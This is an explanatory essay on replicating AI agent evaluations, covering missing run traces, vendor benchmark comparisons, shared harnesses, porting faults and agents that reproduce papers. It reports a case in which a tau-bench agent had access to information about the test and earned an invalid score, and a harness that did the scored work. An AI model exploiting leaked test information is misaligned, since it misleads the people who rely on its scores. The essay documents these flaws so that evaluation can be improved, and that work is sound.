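Many researchers release their code but not the records of its runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% with execution records or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The sample is small and covers one kind of agent.

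Execution records, or traces, let others check a result without paying to run it again. HAL publishes all of its traces, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The traces revealed that an agent designed for τ-bench had access to information about the test that it shouldn't have had, which made its result invalid. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they removed the agent from their analysis. Hardy and colleagues used HAL's published results to estimate reliability without running any tasks themselves.

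### Who benefits from a replication?

Commercial interest gives companies a reason to repeat a competitor's test, which is why memory systems have been checked so much, but it also affects the results. Mem0, Zep, Letta and Memori Labs each published a LoCoMo comparison in which their own system beat the competing memory systems. Zep and Letta each compared a new score for their own product with the score Mem0 had already published, so each comparison combined two different set-ups.

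A result is more credible when it goes against the tester's interest. For example, Zep reports 90.2% for itself and 90.4% for its competitor Mem0 on LongMemEval, and describes the two as equally accurate. Companies could produce more such results if they agreed in advance on the questions, the answering model and the judge, and each configured its own product.

Researchers without a product to sell have less reason to repeat someone else's work. A successful replication adds little that looks new, while a failed one can lead to a long argument about who made the mistake. This explanation is plausible but has less direct evidence than the others. Some projects have started to give credit for such work. The Harbor paper lists as contributors dozens of people who adapted benchmarks, and Salunkhe and colleagues mention a challenge at the 2026 ICML conference for reproducing papers with agents.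 The challenge's organisers rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false, a sensible precaution when participants can gain attention by reporting a failure.

### Shared software and ported benchmarks

HAL's main remedy is software that runs many agents on many benchmarks through one interface. It uses hundreds of virtual machines at once and has cut evaluations from weeks to hours. It also removed some faults that would have distorted the results. For example, LiteLLM, a library that connects harnesses to different companies' models, didn't support GPT-5's reasoning at first.

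The same example shows the risk of sharing software. If several teams had tested GPT-5 through that library before the repair, they would all have run the model without proper reasoning support. Their scores might have agreed closely and still have been too low.

Harbor converts existing benchmarks to a common format. This reduces the number of connections needed between m benchmarks and n agents from as many as m × n to m + n, so 80 benchmarks and 22 agents need 102 connections instead of 1,760. Shi and colleagues check each converted benchmark by running the same agent and model several times on the original and converted versions and comparing the average scores. Three rounds of reviewers also inspect the code.

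These checks missed a fault in the conversion of GAIA2, a benchmark with simulated events, which people found later when they examined the hardest tasks. On all four GAIA2 tasks they examined, the events that the scorer was waiting for never happened, so every agent ran out of time. A fault like this is easy to miss in a comparison of averages if it affects only a few tasks, or tasks that agents would mostly fail anyway.

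A faithful conversion also preserves the original benchmark's mistakes. Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks they reviewed because the tasks were broken. One task from SWE-bench Pro required exact labels and log messages that were not in the instructions. Both versions of such a task will reject the same correct solution, so the comparison will count as a success.

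Still, the common format has let researchers test the disputed claim that the harness matters more than the model on far more tasks. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, using both Terminus 2 and the harness made by each model's developer. After adjusting for the benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so this result doesn't test Zhang and colleagues' thesis about closely matched models. But it suggests that the harness is unlikely to usually matter more than the model when models differ that much.

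### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators have produced some of the most informative results so far. Epoch AI's runs matched developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, while Xia and colleagues measured Memory-R2 almost 10 points below its published score. Wang and colleagues re-examined harness evolution and found no average gain on held-out tasks.

An outside evaluator still has to configure the systems and may know them less well than their developers do. Zep, for example, would have the same complaint if an independent laboratory had put the dates in the wrong place. Independence removes the motive to make a competitor look bad, but an evaluator can still misconfigure a system by accident. Evaluators can reduce that risk by asking developers to review the configuration while keeping control of the tasks, the scoring and the decision to publish.

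### Agents that reproduce papers

AI agents could eventually do much of the work of replication. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four of them on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, they chose in advance one central result from the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim. The agent had to run an experiment itself and get within a tolerance of that result. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

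The success rate depended on what the paper's authors had released. The second column gives each group's share of the 687 papers that passed an automated check. The remaining 10% were unsuitable.

| Released with the paper | Share of papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

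Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, reproducing 27 of the 100 papers. Weighting its success rate in each group by how common that group is suggests it would reproduce about 30% of eligible papers, assuming that papers needing more computing power than the study allowed are no harder to reproduce.

The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of the time allotted. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This suggests that improving how agents work would help more than giving them more computing time. The study didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and each agent tried each paper only once, so the rates probably understate what agents can do.

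Agents do much better when someone has already established that the code works. In CORE-Bench, they rerun the released code of papers known to be reproducible. Salunkhe and colleagues describe this benchmark as effectively saturated, citing a 2026 study by Nadgir and colleagues. Agents can therefore already make many reruns easy, but they are much less reliable at rebuilding an experiment from incomplete materials.

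RECLAIM provides little direct evidence about agent benchmarks, because it excludes papers that depend on paid model services, and most evaluations of commercial agents do. A failed attempt is also weak evidence against a paper, because even the best agent still fails on 59% of papers with complete materials. A success is more useful, provided the grader can tell that the agent really ran the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from logs and saved outputs. Its verdicts on which papers had been reproduced agreed with human graders' at an F₁ of 0.82, so people still need to check individual verdicts.

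### What a successful rerun can miss

A rerun repeats the original procedure, including its mistakes. On the original ComtradeBench, every rerun of the seven models would have returned the same near-perfect score, although the harness, not the models, had done the work being scored. HAL's τ-bench agent with data leakage would also have kept its inflated score however often anyone reran it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a successful rerun can add. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a published gain is real and a 40% chance that it comes from a flaw in the scorer. A rerun succeeds 95% of the time if the gain is real and 90% of the time if it comes from the flaw. After a success, the chance that the gain is real is

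(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) ≈ 0.61.

Now suppose that another team writes a new scorer and uses new tasks. It finds the gain 80% of the time if the gain is real and 10% of the time otherwise. After a success, the chance is

(0.6 × 0.80) / (0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 0.92.

A rerun barely changes the odds that a claim is true if it would have reproduced the reported result either way. It is still worth doing if the main worry is a typing error or an invented number.

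Each kind of change tests a different explanation for a gain. If the gain still appears in a new harness, it doesn't depend on the details of the old one. If it holds on new tasks, preferably written by someone else, the method hasn't merely adapted to the original tasks or learned their answers. A new scorer tests whether the original one was rewarding the wrong thing.

A replication that changes everything at once is convincing if it succeeds but hard to interpret if it fails, so it is best to start with a rerun and then change one part at a time. Hebb Mind's developers changed only the judge prompt in a LoCoMo evaluation. When they graded the same saved answers with Mem0's prompt instead of their own, the score rose from 73.8% to 77.9%. If the prompt had a similar effect on Zep's score, about 4 points, it could account for less than half of the 9-point difference between Mem0's original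 score for Zep and Zep's corrected one.
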